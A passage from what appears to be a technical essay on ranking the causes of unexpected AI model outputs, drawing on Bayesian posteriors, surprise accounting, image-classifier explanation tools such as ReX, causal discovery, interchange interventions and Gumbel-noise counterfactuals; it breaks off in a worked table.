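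Posterior probability gives the opposite verdict on rare facts. Calculating it for the rhyming chatbot requires one more assumption, about how the facts combine. Suppose that each missing fact multiplies the behaviour rate by a fixed factor, which is 1/9 for the tone, 1/3 for the lyric and 17/18 for the tab. Across all the prompts the chatbot usually gets, it then rhymes about 30% of the time. If the engineer knows only that it rhymed once, the figures are:

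| | A: playful tone | B: song lyric | C: stray tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| How many times more likely the fact makes the rhyme | 1.05 | 2.73 | 1.06 |
| Posterior probability | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The middle row, explanatory power, gives the order B, C, A, the same as the engineer's scores. The posterior restores the order A, B, C.

Simplicity theory, a theory of what people find surprising or relevant, arrives at a similar preference by another route. Sileno and Dessalles (2023), in *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness*, define how unexpected a situation s is as

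U(s) = C_W(s) − C_D(s)

Both terms are measured in bits. C_W is the length of the shortest causal path by which the world, as the observer understands it, could have produced the situation, and C_D is the length of the shortest description of the situation. A situation is therefore unexpected if it is simpler to describe than to explain. This is why a lottery draw of 11111 surprises people more than 64178, even though both are equally likely in a fair lottery.

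The shortest causal path runs through the best explanation:

C_W(s) = minimum over causes c of [C_W(c) + C_W(s given c)]

The first part is the number of bits needed to produce the cause, and the second is the number needed to get from the cause to the situation. Sileno and Dessalles match these to the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule, each expressed as a negative logarithm. With the chatbot's probabilities, the path through the playful tone takes 1.75 bits, the path through the lyric 4.62 and the path through the tab 5.99.

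The description term C_D does not depend on the cause, so it does not affect how causes are ranked. In this theory, surprise at the output is a reason to look for a cause, and the best cause is the least surprising one that leads to the output. Sileno and Dessalles present the correspondence with Bayes' rule as a conjecture. They say that several experiments have confirmed the theory's predictions about what people find unexpected, but those experiments don't show that people want to hear the least surprising cause.

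### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to predict what neural networks will do from their internal structure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes judging an explanation by adding up two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An explanation ranks higher when the sum of two amounts is lower. The first grows with every coincidence the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once someone has the explanation.

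ARC's worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, although the gates look randomly arranged.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
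| Also that each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing it uses one bit and saves about 150. The pattern of NOT gates saves only slightly more bits than it uses. Together with the last pattern, however, it shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half. The final OR gate therefore always has one TRUE input, so it always outputs TRUE.

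The same method works for the rhyming chatbot. Suppose the engineer assumes the more likely value of each fact that the explanation leaves out: a playful tone, no lyric and no tab. The chatbot should then rhyme 28% of the time, but it rhymes in 27 of 30 responses (90%).

| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.57 | 50.57 |
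| Stray tab | 4.32 | 48.44 | 52.76 |
| Song lyric | 4.32 | 14.54 | 18.86 |
| Song lyric and stray tab | 8.64 | 14.07 | 22.71 |

The lyric is just as improbable as the tab, but it removes far more surprise than it adds. Surprise accounting rejects the tab without needing a cut-off, because the tab adds more surprise than it removes. Mentioning the playful tone removes none because the engineer had already assumed it. For a single rhyming response, the lyric would remove only 1.58 bits, too little to offset what it adds, so mentioning it is justified only after three rhyming responses in a row.

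These totals depend on what the engineer assumes by default, just as ARC's one bit for the OR gate depends on treating AND and OR as equally likely. They also come from treating the chatbot as a black box, whereas ARC wants explanations based on a network's parameters, which are much harder to produce. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a network counts as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For a network with 10 parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers, ARC has an explanation with a total surprise of about 40 bits, which it considers plausibly low enough. Its researchers put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it. Their focus has since shifted from surprise accounting towards whether reasoning from a network's structure can estimate its accuracy as efficiently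 as sampling.

### Before and after the test

Much of the conflict disappears once we know whether anyone has tested the explanation. Before the engineer opens the prompt, "the customer pasted a song lyric" is a guess. Its posterior probability is 0.14 after one rhyming response, so the engineer would be right to look at the system prompt first. A low prior counts against an untested hypothesis because it may well be false.

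Once the engineer has read the prompt and rerun it with each fact removed in turn, all three facts are certain and their effects are known. The lyric's low prior probability is no longer a reason to doubt that it was there, and instead measures how much the engineer learned by finding it, which is 4.32 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for the playful tone. A fact's surprise, which counts against it when the engineer is choosing what to investigate, therefore counts in its favor when they are choosing what to report.

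Evidence can cause this change even if the prompt stays hidden. After 27 of 30 responses rhyme, the posterior probability of the lyric is almost 1, while that of the tab is still about 0.07.

This distinction also helps with an objection that Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard raise in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*: an explanation can score a perfect 1 on Halpern and Pearl's measure of explanation quality however improbable it is. This would be a serious flaw if engineers used the measure to decide what to investigate, since they could end up pursuing one far-fetched idea after another, but it does no harm when someone has already confirmed the explanation.

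However, some causes can be confirmed more firmly than others. The engineer can rerun a prompt thirty times in a few minutes, but OpenAI could not cheaply train a second model without the reward that favoured goblins. The evidence for a cause in training is usually indirect, so the cause's prior probability should still count, and an explainer should be wary of ranking it higher because it makes a surprising story.

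Surprise accounting doesn't fit the distinction neatly. ARC counts 23 bits of surprise for the pattern of gates, even though anyone can confirm the pattern by looking at the circuit. The bits therefore reflect a coincidence that the explanation uses without explaining, not doubt about whether the pattern is there. In ARC's example, the coincidence can be explained, because the circuit's designer built one half by negating the other. Similarly, attributing the rhymes to the lyric doesn't explain why a customer would put a song lyric in a billing question. An improbable cause can be true, effective and informative and still leave the asker with another "why?". That is a fair reason to count improbability against it if the asker wants an explanation that stops somewhere unsurprising.

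### Explanations that differ between askers

The harder dispute is whether two people should get different answers about the same output. Mahon and colleagues' definition implies that they sometimes should, because it depends on the asker's prior beliefs. In the constructed case, the engineer would hear about the lyric first, and the customer would hear about the tone first.

Letting the asker's surprise change the ranking of causes has real drawbacks. The same system could give two people different main causes for the same output. An auditor reading many explanations could not tell whether the top cause changed because of the chatbot or because of who was asking. The explainer also usually has to guess what the asker believed, so some of the differences would be mistakes.

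The effect sizes do not depend on who is asking, though. An explainer can give everyone the same figures (0.80, 0.60 and 0.05) and use the asker's beliefs only to decide which to present first. This answers the auditor's complaint, but it works less well in a chat window with room for one sentence, because the asker sees only what comes first.

A ranking based on surprise must also specify whether the surprise is that a factor was present or that it was a cause. The customer knows that the lyric was in the message but may not know that it made the chatbot rhyme. Harding and colleagues also consider a version of the thatched-house example in which Bob already knows that the drought was a cause of the fire but is unsure about the thatch. He may be deciding whether to replace his own roof or whether to move somewhere wetter, and the speaker considers the two decisions equally likely. If the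 fire needed both the drought and the thatch, the better answer is the thatch. It is worth mentioning because Bob did not know it was a cause, even though he knew that the house was thatched.

The basic definition in *Causes and Explanations* tests only whether the asker is certain of the fact. The lyric could therefore count as an explanation for a customer who is 99% sure of having pasted it, but not for one who is completely sure. The score used above has a milder version of the same fault, since it gives the lyric 0.006 for the first customer and 0 for the second.

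A better score would use how likely the asker thought it was that the fact was a cause. Suppose the customer thought there was a 70% chance that the playful tone had contributed to the rhymes and a 10% chance that the lyric had. Multiplying each effect by the customer's probability that the fact was not a cause gives 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 for the tone and 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 for the lyric. The lyric again ranks first, which seems right for most customers. Mahon and colleagues' proposal could accommodate this if "the lyric made the chatbot rhyme" counts as one of the candidate facts.

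### Informativeness against causal relevance in human judgements

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) compared the two considerations directly in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, although they studied people's explanations of a game character rather than of an AI model. They showed 41 people short animations of a player who has to find keys hidden in boxes, unlock doors and reach a treasure chest. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The instructions did not mention explanation or any particular listener.

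The researchers scored each statement three ways. Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given the player's moves. Informativity is how much the statement would change the beliefs of a listener who can see the puzzle but has drawn no conclusions from the moves. Causal relevance depends on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief and whether the belief would have been enough to produce the actions. They then measured how closely each score predicted people's average rankings.

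| Score | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Agreement between two halves of the participants was 0.94, so causal relevance by itself came fairly close to the best that any score could do. Adding informativity made no difference. If the player walks to box 1, "the player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" sounds like an explanation, but "the player believes that box 2 is empty" does not, even if it is almost certainly true and new to the listener. This weakens the case for the stray tab and supports checking effects before considering novelty.

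It would be too quick to conclude that surprise doesn't matter, because the causal score already contains a term for it:

causal relevance = [(1 − N) × necessity]ᵃ × [N × sufficiency]ᵇ

N is the probability that the player would have the belief, given what had happened earlier in the game. The factor 1 − N gives unexpected beliefs a higher score, and the factor N does the same for expected ones. The researchers chose the weights a = 1.6 and b = 10 to fit the participants' rankings as closely as possible. With necessity and sufficiency held fixed, these weights make the score highest when N is about 0.86. The best-fitting version therefore favours beliefs that were fairly likely but not certain, rather than surprising ones. The figure of 0.86 is not very reliable, because 10 was the largest weight the researchers tried.

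Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their scenarios do not separate the scores well. The combination of accuracy and informativity correlated with causal relevance at 0.81, so the two often predicted the same ranking. The study may also have understated the effect of informativity, because participants had not been asked a question and had no listener to inform.

### A study that could settle the rest

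A decisive study would use real outputs from an AI model and vary the size of a fact's effect separately from how surprising the fact is. Researchers would start with unexpected outputs for which they had already measured the effects of many prompt edits. Before seeing any results, participants would rate how likely each fact was to be in the prompt and how likely it was to have influenced the output. The researchers could then select, for each participant, pairs of facts that had equal effects but were not equally expected, and pairs that were equally expected but had different effects.

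Each participant would receive one cause, selected by a randomly assigned rule: largest effect, effect times surprise, or effect times surprise with small effects removed. They would rate the explanation and then use it, for example to predict how the model would respond to edits they had not seen, or to rewrite the prompt to stop the behaviour. Ratings alone could not show whether surprise should change the ranking, because people may enjoy a surprising answer that doesn't help them.

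If surprise should affect the ranking, then between two causes with equal effects, the one a participant did not expect should improve that participant's predictions more. That cause should also help less when given to someone who already knew about it. If ranking by effect alone works just as well for everyone, there is little reason to accept explanations that depend on who asks.

A brief search found no study of this kind, though one may exist. Much of the material for such a study already exists. Karvonen and colleagues ran between 5 and 15 prompt experiments on each of thousands of unexpected behaviours, which would supply the measured effects. In their tests, AI agents rather than people predicted the results of the prompt edits, so researchers would still need to find out what human askers had expected.

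## Ranking causes when the causal structure is unknown

Every ranking so far has relied on a causal model. In the refusal example, we stipulated that the chatbot refuses any request containing "kill the child" or "execute the parent". An engineer investigating a real refusal has the request, the output and perhaps the weights, but no simple equation connecting them.

An engineer who doesn't know the causal structure can include that uncertainty in the explanation, assume the simplest possible structure and run tests, try to learn the structure from data, use a definition of cause that needs no equations, or look inside the network. Each option depends on an assumption, and if that assumption is false, the wrong cause may be ranked first.

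### Including the uncertainty in the explanation

*Causes and Explanations* has a more general definition for people who are unsure about the causal model as well as the facts. K is then a set of pairs, each with a causal model and a context. A general explanation is also a pair, (ψ, X = x), where ψ is a causal formula (a statement about what would happen under some intervention) and X = x is a set of facts, as before. The facts have to meet the conditions for an explanation only in the causal models where ψ is true.

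Suppose the programmer considers four rules possible, with the probabilities below. K pairs each rule with the original request and with the versions that lack one or both phrases.

| Rule | Chance | Is "kill the child" enough by itself? | Is "execute the parent" enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "kill the child" matters | 60% | yes | no |
| Only "execute the parent" matters | 10% | no | yes |
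| Either phrase is enough | 20% | yes | yes |
| It takes both | 10% | no | no |

Without a causal formula, the only explanation is that the request contained both phrases, because together they guarantee a refusal under all four rules and neither does so alone. Now let ψ be the formula [A ← 1, B ← 0](R = 1), which means "a request with only 'kill the child' would get a refusal". Given ψ, "kill the child" is an explanation by itself. ψ has an 80% chance of being true, while the matching formula for "execute the parent" has a 30% chance. Saying more about the rule therefore lets an explanation mention fewer phrases, but makes it more likely to be wrong.

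*Causality Without Causal Models* notes that uncertainty about the model can also be represented in the context. An extra outside variable selects one of the four rules, so a single equation covers them all. This is tidier, but outside variables can't be causes in Halpern and Pearl's framework. An engineer who wants to name the rule itself as a cause needs an ordinary variable for whatever set it, such as a strict system prompt.

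The approach assumes that the true rule is on the list. Suppose the chatbot refused because the account was new. "The request contained both phrases" would still guarantee a refusal under every rule the programmer considered, even though the phrases had nothing to do with this refusal. Adding "some other rule" to the list does not help, because without an equation for that rule, the programmer cannot work out what an edit would do.

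### Testing a black box

An engineer who can rerun the system does not have to guess its rule. In a two-layer causal model, input features affect the output but not one another, so the engineer can answer a counterfactual question about the input by changing it and observing the output.

The engineer still has to decide which inputs count as possible. Chockler and Halpern discuss a photo of a cat in which the candidate explanation is the cat's head. If every image is possible, β is at most the share of images that the classifier would label "cat" after someone pasted the head on top. But if K contains only photos in which the whole cat is clearly visible, changing the head might never remove the label, because the body would be enough to keep it. Then α would be 0 and a good explanation would fail.

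For rare events, a narrower set of inputs works better, so they explain "no tumour" using scans of patients with suspected tumours. They also suggest a shortcut, which is to use a grid of small dark patches spaced more closely than the smallest tumour the classifier can recognise. Tumours look light on these scans, so the patches leave no room for one. The shortcut depends on knowing what tumours look like, and a similar grid couldn't show that a photo contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

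Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a program called ReX that searches for explanations in this way. They give every pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a masking value replaces it. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when everything else is masked. ReX approximates it as follows:

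1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, and query the classifier with every combination of them.
2. Score each rectangle by the size of the smallest combination that includes it, gets the original label and has no unnecessary members. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and two that are enough only together score 1/2 each.
3. Divide the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat. If two rectangles need each other, keep one intact while dividing the other, then do the reverse.
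4. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
5. Start again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and average each pixel's scores.
6. Add pixels to a masked image, highest score first, until the classifier gives the original label.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas an exact search would need exponentially many. But the final set may contain some unnecessary pixels.

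The score in step 2 approximates what Chockler and colleagues call sufficient responsibility, which differs from the degree of responsibility defined earlier. In the refusal example, each phrase is enough by itself, so its sufficient responsibility is 1, but its degree of responsibility is 1/2 because removing it alone changes nothing. In the randomNum case, sufficient responsibility is 1/2 and the degree of responsibility is 1. ReX therefore ranks features by how much they contribute to guaranteeing the output, whereas someone who wants to prevent the output needs a ranking by degree of responsibility.

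### How well ReX works

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three image classifiers. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal gradients, while the others in the table need only its outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one image, RISE averages over random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. To make the tools' results comparable, the researchers applied step 6 to each tool's pixel ranking. For ImageNet photos, the table gives the average share of the image included in the resulting explanation.

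| | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX found the smallest explanations for all three classifiers, in about six seconds per image. However, its definition of an explanation requires small size, so other measures matter too. One is how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are restored in ranked order. By this measure, LIME did better than ReX on ViT in all four image collections. The researchers do not explain why explanations for ViT are so much larger.

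The ranking can also hide ties. In a photo of a bus with a person in front of it, either the rear tyre alone or the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one was enough for the label "bus". A photo of a starfish had four separate explanations. ReX's scores preserve these alternatives, but a user who sees only the first set of pixels may think covering it would change the label.

Measuring sufficiency against a masked background is a problem when that background already produces the output. If the classifier labels a completely masked image "cat", the explanation of "cat" is the empty set. Similarly, a chatbot could easily give a cheerful greeting in response to an empty prompt. No part of the prompt is then necessary for the greeting, so an engineer has to look elsewhere for the cause.

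### Explaining the crashes of a simulated car

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-layer model to software-controlled machines. In its example, a neural network steers a simulated self-driving car along a track with obstacles, and the goal is to find which obstacles explain a crash. Removing an obstacle corresponds to masking a pixel.

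The car acts over time, so the method needs three changes. The adapted method keeps the shape of the track fixed, because the track determines where obstacles can go. It excludes any obstacle that the car's sensors had not detected before the crash. It also requires the rerun to produce the same type of failure, which here means a collision with the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but it hits something else, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash.

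The last change also matters for language models. If an edit replaces one wrong answer with a different wrong answer, a test that records only whether the answer is wrong will miss the effect.

The researchers explained 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. One algorithm tried every subset of the observed obstacles. A second used random removals to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, added obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurred, and then looked for a smaller subset that still caused the crash. Its explanations had a median of two or three obstacles, the same as those from the exhaustive search. Without the final step, the median was between 5 and 9.5. The table shows the median number of simulation runs.

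| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | 100 random removals, then search | 200 random removals, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

Elimelech and colleagues' claim that the second algorithm needed fewer runs than the exhaustive search is true for the harder crashes if the estimate of responsibility is good enough. With six obstacles, the algorithm took more than twice as many runs as the exhaustive search, and with 15 obstacles and only 100 random removals it also took more. An engineer with a short prompt may do better to test every combination.

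They also acknowledge that their explanations identify what was sufficient to cause a crash, and that sets of obstacles whose removal would have prevented it may be better explanations of failures. This seems right, since most people who ask about a crash want to prevent another.

### When input features affect one another

The two-layer model gives wrong answers when changing one feature would change another. Chockler and Halpern give an example with two pixels that have separate power switches, where lighting the first pixel forces the second one off. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. With both switches on, the first pixel is lit and the second is dark. A tool that treats the pixels as independent correctly picks out the first pixel, but wrongly implies that the image would lose the label if that pixel were dark. Cutting the power to the first pixel lets the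 second light up, so the image is still "active".

Chockler and Halpern say that independence generally doesn't hold for images, because pixels showing a cat's ear should have pixels showing an eye below them. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues argue that it does hold, because pixels are correlated but do not cause one another. Covering an ear with a black patch leaves every other pixel unchanged. These claims are about different interventions. The second is right about editing an image file, but it doesn't cover how the classifier would have labeled the image if the cat had turned its head, because that change to the scene would change thousands of pixels together.

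Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, combine a neural network with a causal model of its inputs. In their example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. In the causal model, income affects expenses, both affect cashflow, and cashflow and the guarantor affect exposure. Each equation in the model also includes an outside variable that can reverse the equation's usual result.

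High expenses are an actual cause of the classification, because without them the score falls to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if unsecured exposure keeps its actual value. For this applicant, the outside variable reverses the equation for exposure, so removing the negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure and keep the applicant high-risk. A method that assumes the features are independent would miss this side effect and recommend fixing only the cashflow.

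To find such causes exactly, a program has to consider three options for every variable: change it, hold it at its actual value, or let it follow its equation. With 28 variables, there are 3²⁸ combinations, or about 23 trillion. Strobel and colleagues avoid testing each one. Their algorithm picks a candidate cause, leaves open whether each other variable is held or follows its equation, and calculates a range that must contain the network's output in every case.

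If the whole range is above the threshold, the candidate cannot be a cause in any of these cases, and the algorithm drops them all. If the whole range is below the threshold, the candidate passes. Otherwise, the algorithm picks one variable and calculates a narrower range for each of its two options. For income, the first range runs from 0.08 to 1.00, which includes the threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm has to split the cases further. Once it has done this for cashflow and expenses, all the ranges lie above 0.5, so income is not a cause by itself. The algorithm tries small sets of variables before larger ones and skips any set that contains a cause already found.

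On artificial test problems with a limit of 180 seconds each, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables. Its median time with 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. It failed on a third of runs with 30 variables and on all runs with 34. An exhaustive search took 92 seconds with 20 variables and ran out of time with 22 or more. Whenever both methods finished, they found the same causes.

In the same experiments, methods that assumed independence reported 59% more causes but found only a third of the true minimal ones. About three-quarters of the sets they reported changed the output but contained unnecessary features. In a case study of 11 households that a network had flagged for checks on their food benefits, ignoring the dependencies raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious.

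All of these figures are valid only if the causal model of the inputs is correct. Strobel and colleagues built the causal model for the households from federal regulations, which state how income, deductions and benefits are related. Nobody has comparable rules for how the features of an ordinary prompt are related. The method also works only for yes-or-no variables, and it does not rank the causes it finds, so someone who receives 23 minimal causes still has to choose one by responsibility, abnormality or surprise.

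### Learning the structure from data

If nobody can write down the causal model, a causal discovery algorithm may be able to learn part of it. The algorithm tests, across many cases, which variables remain correlated when others are held constant, and infers which causal graphs could have produced that pattern. Several graphs usually fit, so the result also depends on assumptions, such as which variables come last.

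In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) learn a causal graph from a classifier's predictions for many images and features of those images that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing. They assume that the prediction cannot cause the features, but allow for hidden common causes. These matter because a bird's species affects both its wings and its bill, so the shape of the bill may be correlated with the prediction even if the classifier uses only the wings. The graph can distinguish features that influence the prediction from those that are only correlated with it, although some links remain undetermined.

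The algorithms in this family assume that a cause is statistically associated with its effect. Suppose a chatbot refuses when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present in half of all requests. The refusal rate is then 50% whether or not the first feature is present, and the same is true of the second. An algorithm that starts by deleting links between uncorrelated variables will delete the links from both features to the refusal, although together they completely determine it. Editing a prompt to produce each of the four combinations of features would reveal the rule.

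Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to learn how a language model itself relates concepts when it classifies a text. Their method has four phases:

- The model labels a set of texts, for example diagnosing patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
- The model proposes concepts that distinguish the labels, such as sensitivity to light. For each text, it then records which labels each concept supports.
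- The model rewrites the texts to add or remove the support that one concept gives to one label. The researchers keep a rewrite only if the intended change occurred and no more than one or two other concepts changed with it. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next.
- A causal discovery algorithm learns a graph from all the rewritten texts. It allows loops, since two concepts might influence each other.

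The rewrites add cases that are rare in the original data. Real patients who are sensitive to light usually have other signs of migraine, so few of the original texts describe light sensitivity without them.

The researchers tested three models on diagnosis, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. There is no true graph to compare with, so they checked whether the direct causes in the learned graph predicted the model's label better than other sets of concepts. On average, the direct causes were more accurate by 2 to 8 percentage points. In the diagnosis task, they predicted the labels of gpt-oss-20b with 67% accuracy, against 59% for the alternatives. The alternatives included every set that lacked at least one of the direct causes, and many of these were small, so beating their average is fairly easy. More impressively, the direct causes ranked among the top three sets in at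 least half of the cases for every model and task, compared with about 12% by chance.

A graph that predicts well can have arrows that point the wrong way. The method requires the label to be the last variable in the graph. But the model that chose "migraine" also judges whether sensitivity to light supports that diagnosis, and its earlier choice may lead it to judge that it does. The graph would then show the concept causing the label when the influence ran the other way. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's annotations can spread through the method, and suggest human audits or checks by other models.

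A graph like this also describes a model's general tendencies on one task. Three models that used similar concepts for diagnosis had different graphs, and those differences could help someone choose between the models. To explain why one patient got an unexpected diagnosis, an engineer would still need the equations and the facts of that case.

### Finding a root cause without a graph

When the output is an extreme event, the engineer may not need the causal graph. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Orchard and colleagues consider a system with many measurements, several of them abnormal at once, and look for the one where the trouble began. They justify choosing the measurement with the highest outlier score when the graph is unknown.

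The rule is based on the comparison that Haghighat and Janzing use to reject explanations. A common event cannot by itself make a much rarer one likely. Suppose a chatbot writes an answer so long that only one in 10,000 is longer. The conversation had an unusually long history, which happens in one in 20 conversations, and the chatbot retrieved an unusually large document, which happens in one in 8,000. A long history can lead to such an answer at most 0.2% of the time, because otherwise answers this long would be more common. The large document could lead to one up to 80% of the time, so it is the better candidate.

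This ranking needs only records of how common each measurement is. It does not show that the document had any effect, so the engineer should still rerun the request without the document.

The rule assumes a single root cause. Suppose two independent faults each occur once in 1,000 requests, and the chatbot's memory fills up only when both occur. The full memory is then a one-in-a-million event with an outlier score of 13.8, while each fault scores 6.9. The rule therefore picks the full memory as the root cause, even though the faults caused it.

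### Causes without structural equations

*Causality Without Causal Models* keeps the main idea of Halpern's definition but removes the equations. All it needs is some way of deciding which counterfactuals are true. Philosophers often do this by similarity: "if A had been false, B would have been false" is true if B is false in the possible worlds most like ours where A is false. A is then a cause of B if it meets three conditions:

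- A and B are both true.
- There is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false.
- No weaker statement than A would do the same job.

C plays the role of the facts that Halpern's definition holds at their actual values. The person applying the definition chooses which statements are allowed as C, and that choice can change the verdict.

The paper gives the example of Bob, who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. Under the definition with equations, running away is a cause of the explosion because some code would have stopped it. Under the new definition, if C can only be a list of plain facts, the answer depends on what Bob would actually have entered. Running away is a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. This seems more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but the paper concedes that the older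 definition may give a better answer for a one-digit code.

The randomNum case raises the same issue. We treat the two parameter names as one fact and count the error as present if at least half of the samples contain it. Changing the names to a and b removes the error, so max and min are a cause under the definition with equations. Changing them to upper and lower does not remove it, so if the programmer would otherwise have chosen those names, max and min were not a cause under the new definition.

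If C can be "the names are max and min, or they are a and b", the names max and min become a cause again, because a and b are then the only alternative. But if C can be any true statement, the definition is useless, because even the rain animation becomes a cause when C is "the rain animation is present, or Gemma gives the right range".

Similarity also allows what philosophers call backtracking, in which a change to one fact alters the facts that led to it. An example is the filter that searches for "execute the parent" only if it has not found "kill the child". When a request contains both phrases, "execute the parent" plays no part in the refusal under Halpern's definition. But if programmers nearly always write the phrases together, the most similar request without "execute the parent" may also lack "kill the child", and the chatbot would answer it. "Execute the parent" would then count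 as a cause unless the engineer requires C to hold the context fixed.

One advantage of the new definition is that a cause can be an "or" statement. When a request contains two phrases and either is enough for a refusal, neither is an actual cause by itself under Halpern's definition. Under the new definition, the cause can be "the request contained at least one of the two phrases," which would have to be false for the programmer to get an answer.

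However, the definition replaces the unknown causal structure with a judgement of how similar two prompts are, and there is no agreed measure of that similarity. Counting changed letters would make "mix" the nearest alternative to "max". Two engineers using different measures could reach opposite verdicts about the same output, and the definition gives no way to decide which is right.

### Swapping internal states

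Two systems can refuse exactly the same requests through different internal processes, and no edit to a prompt will distinguish them. Researchers who can read and change a network's activations can test for the difference with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, record an internal state, and copy that state into a run on another input. If the state holds the value of a variable in some simpler causal model, the output should change as that model predicts.

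Suppose an engineer has two theories about the refusals. In the first, the network checks for each phrase separately and refuses if either check succeeds. In the second, it stops checking once it finds "kill the child", as the filter does. The engineer has found an internal state that seems to hold the result of the check for "execute the parent". The engineer can decide between the theories by copying this state from a request with both phrases into a request with neither.

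| | Separate checks | Stops at the first match |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the second check when both phrases are present | 1 | 0 |
| Output after copying it into a request with neither phrase | refusal | answer |

This is a practical version of the condition for causal abstraction, which requires that changing the network and then translating the result into the simpler model give the same result as changing the simpler model directly. It can also settle a dispute about what caused a refusal. If the network checks for each phrase separately, the actual cause is the pair of phrases, but if it stops at the first match, "kill the child" is a cause by itself.

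But the two theories predict the same output for most swaps. There are four kinds of request to copy from, four to copy into, and two checks to copy, which makes 32 swaps. The predictions differ only in the 2 swaps that copy the second check from a request with both phrases into one that lacks "kill the child". If the network used separate checks, the wrong theory would still predict 94% of the outputs. An engineer who tested a random sample and accepted 90% agreement could easily keep both theories.

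Several causal models can also pass every test because they describe the same network at different levels of detail. For example, the network might check for each phrase in an early layer and combine the results later. A model with one variable for "at least one trigger is present" would then be as correct as a model with two separate checks. The engineer could truthfully report either the single variable or the pair of phrases as the cause, and the choice depends on what the person asking can change.

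Searching for the right internal state gives the engineer further freedom to find a match. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, as in the work of Sutter and colleagues, almost any algorithm will match. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence when the translation is simple and the engineer has chosen swaps for which the rival theories predict different results.

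## What a counterfactual means when the model samples its output

Editing a prompt or copying an internal state shows what a model does in a new run, but that run also uses new random draws. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a separate step called the sampler uses those probabilities to pick one at random.

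Suppose a chatbot refuses a request 90% of the time and an edited version 30% of the time, and it has just refused the original. Asking whether it would have answered the edited version could mean asking how often it answers that version, which is 70% of the time. It could also mean asking whether the edit would have led to an answer in this particular case, if the sampler had behaved exactly as it did. This second question has a definite answer only if "behaved exactly as it did" has a definite meaning.

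### Keeping the random noise fixed

Two groups independently gave it one: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max trick. For every token t in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a noise value u(t) from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds the logarithm of the token's probability and outputs the token with the highest total:

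chosen token = the t that maximises log p(t) + u(t)

This rule picks each token t with probability exactly p(t). All the randomness is now in the noise, so the same prompt with the same noise always gives the same output. To generate a counterfactual, we keep the noise and replace the probabilities with those for the edited prompt.

To see this in the refusal case, treat the whole output as one choice between "refuse" and "answer", and suppose the noise values are 0.50 and 1.50.

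| | Refuse | Answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | log 0.9 + 0.50 = 0.39 | log 0.1 + 1.50 = −0.80 | refusal |
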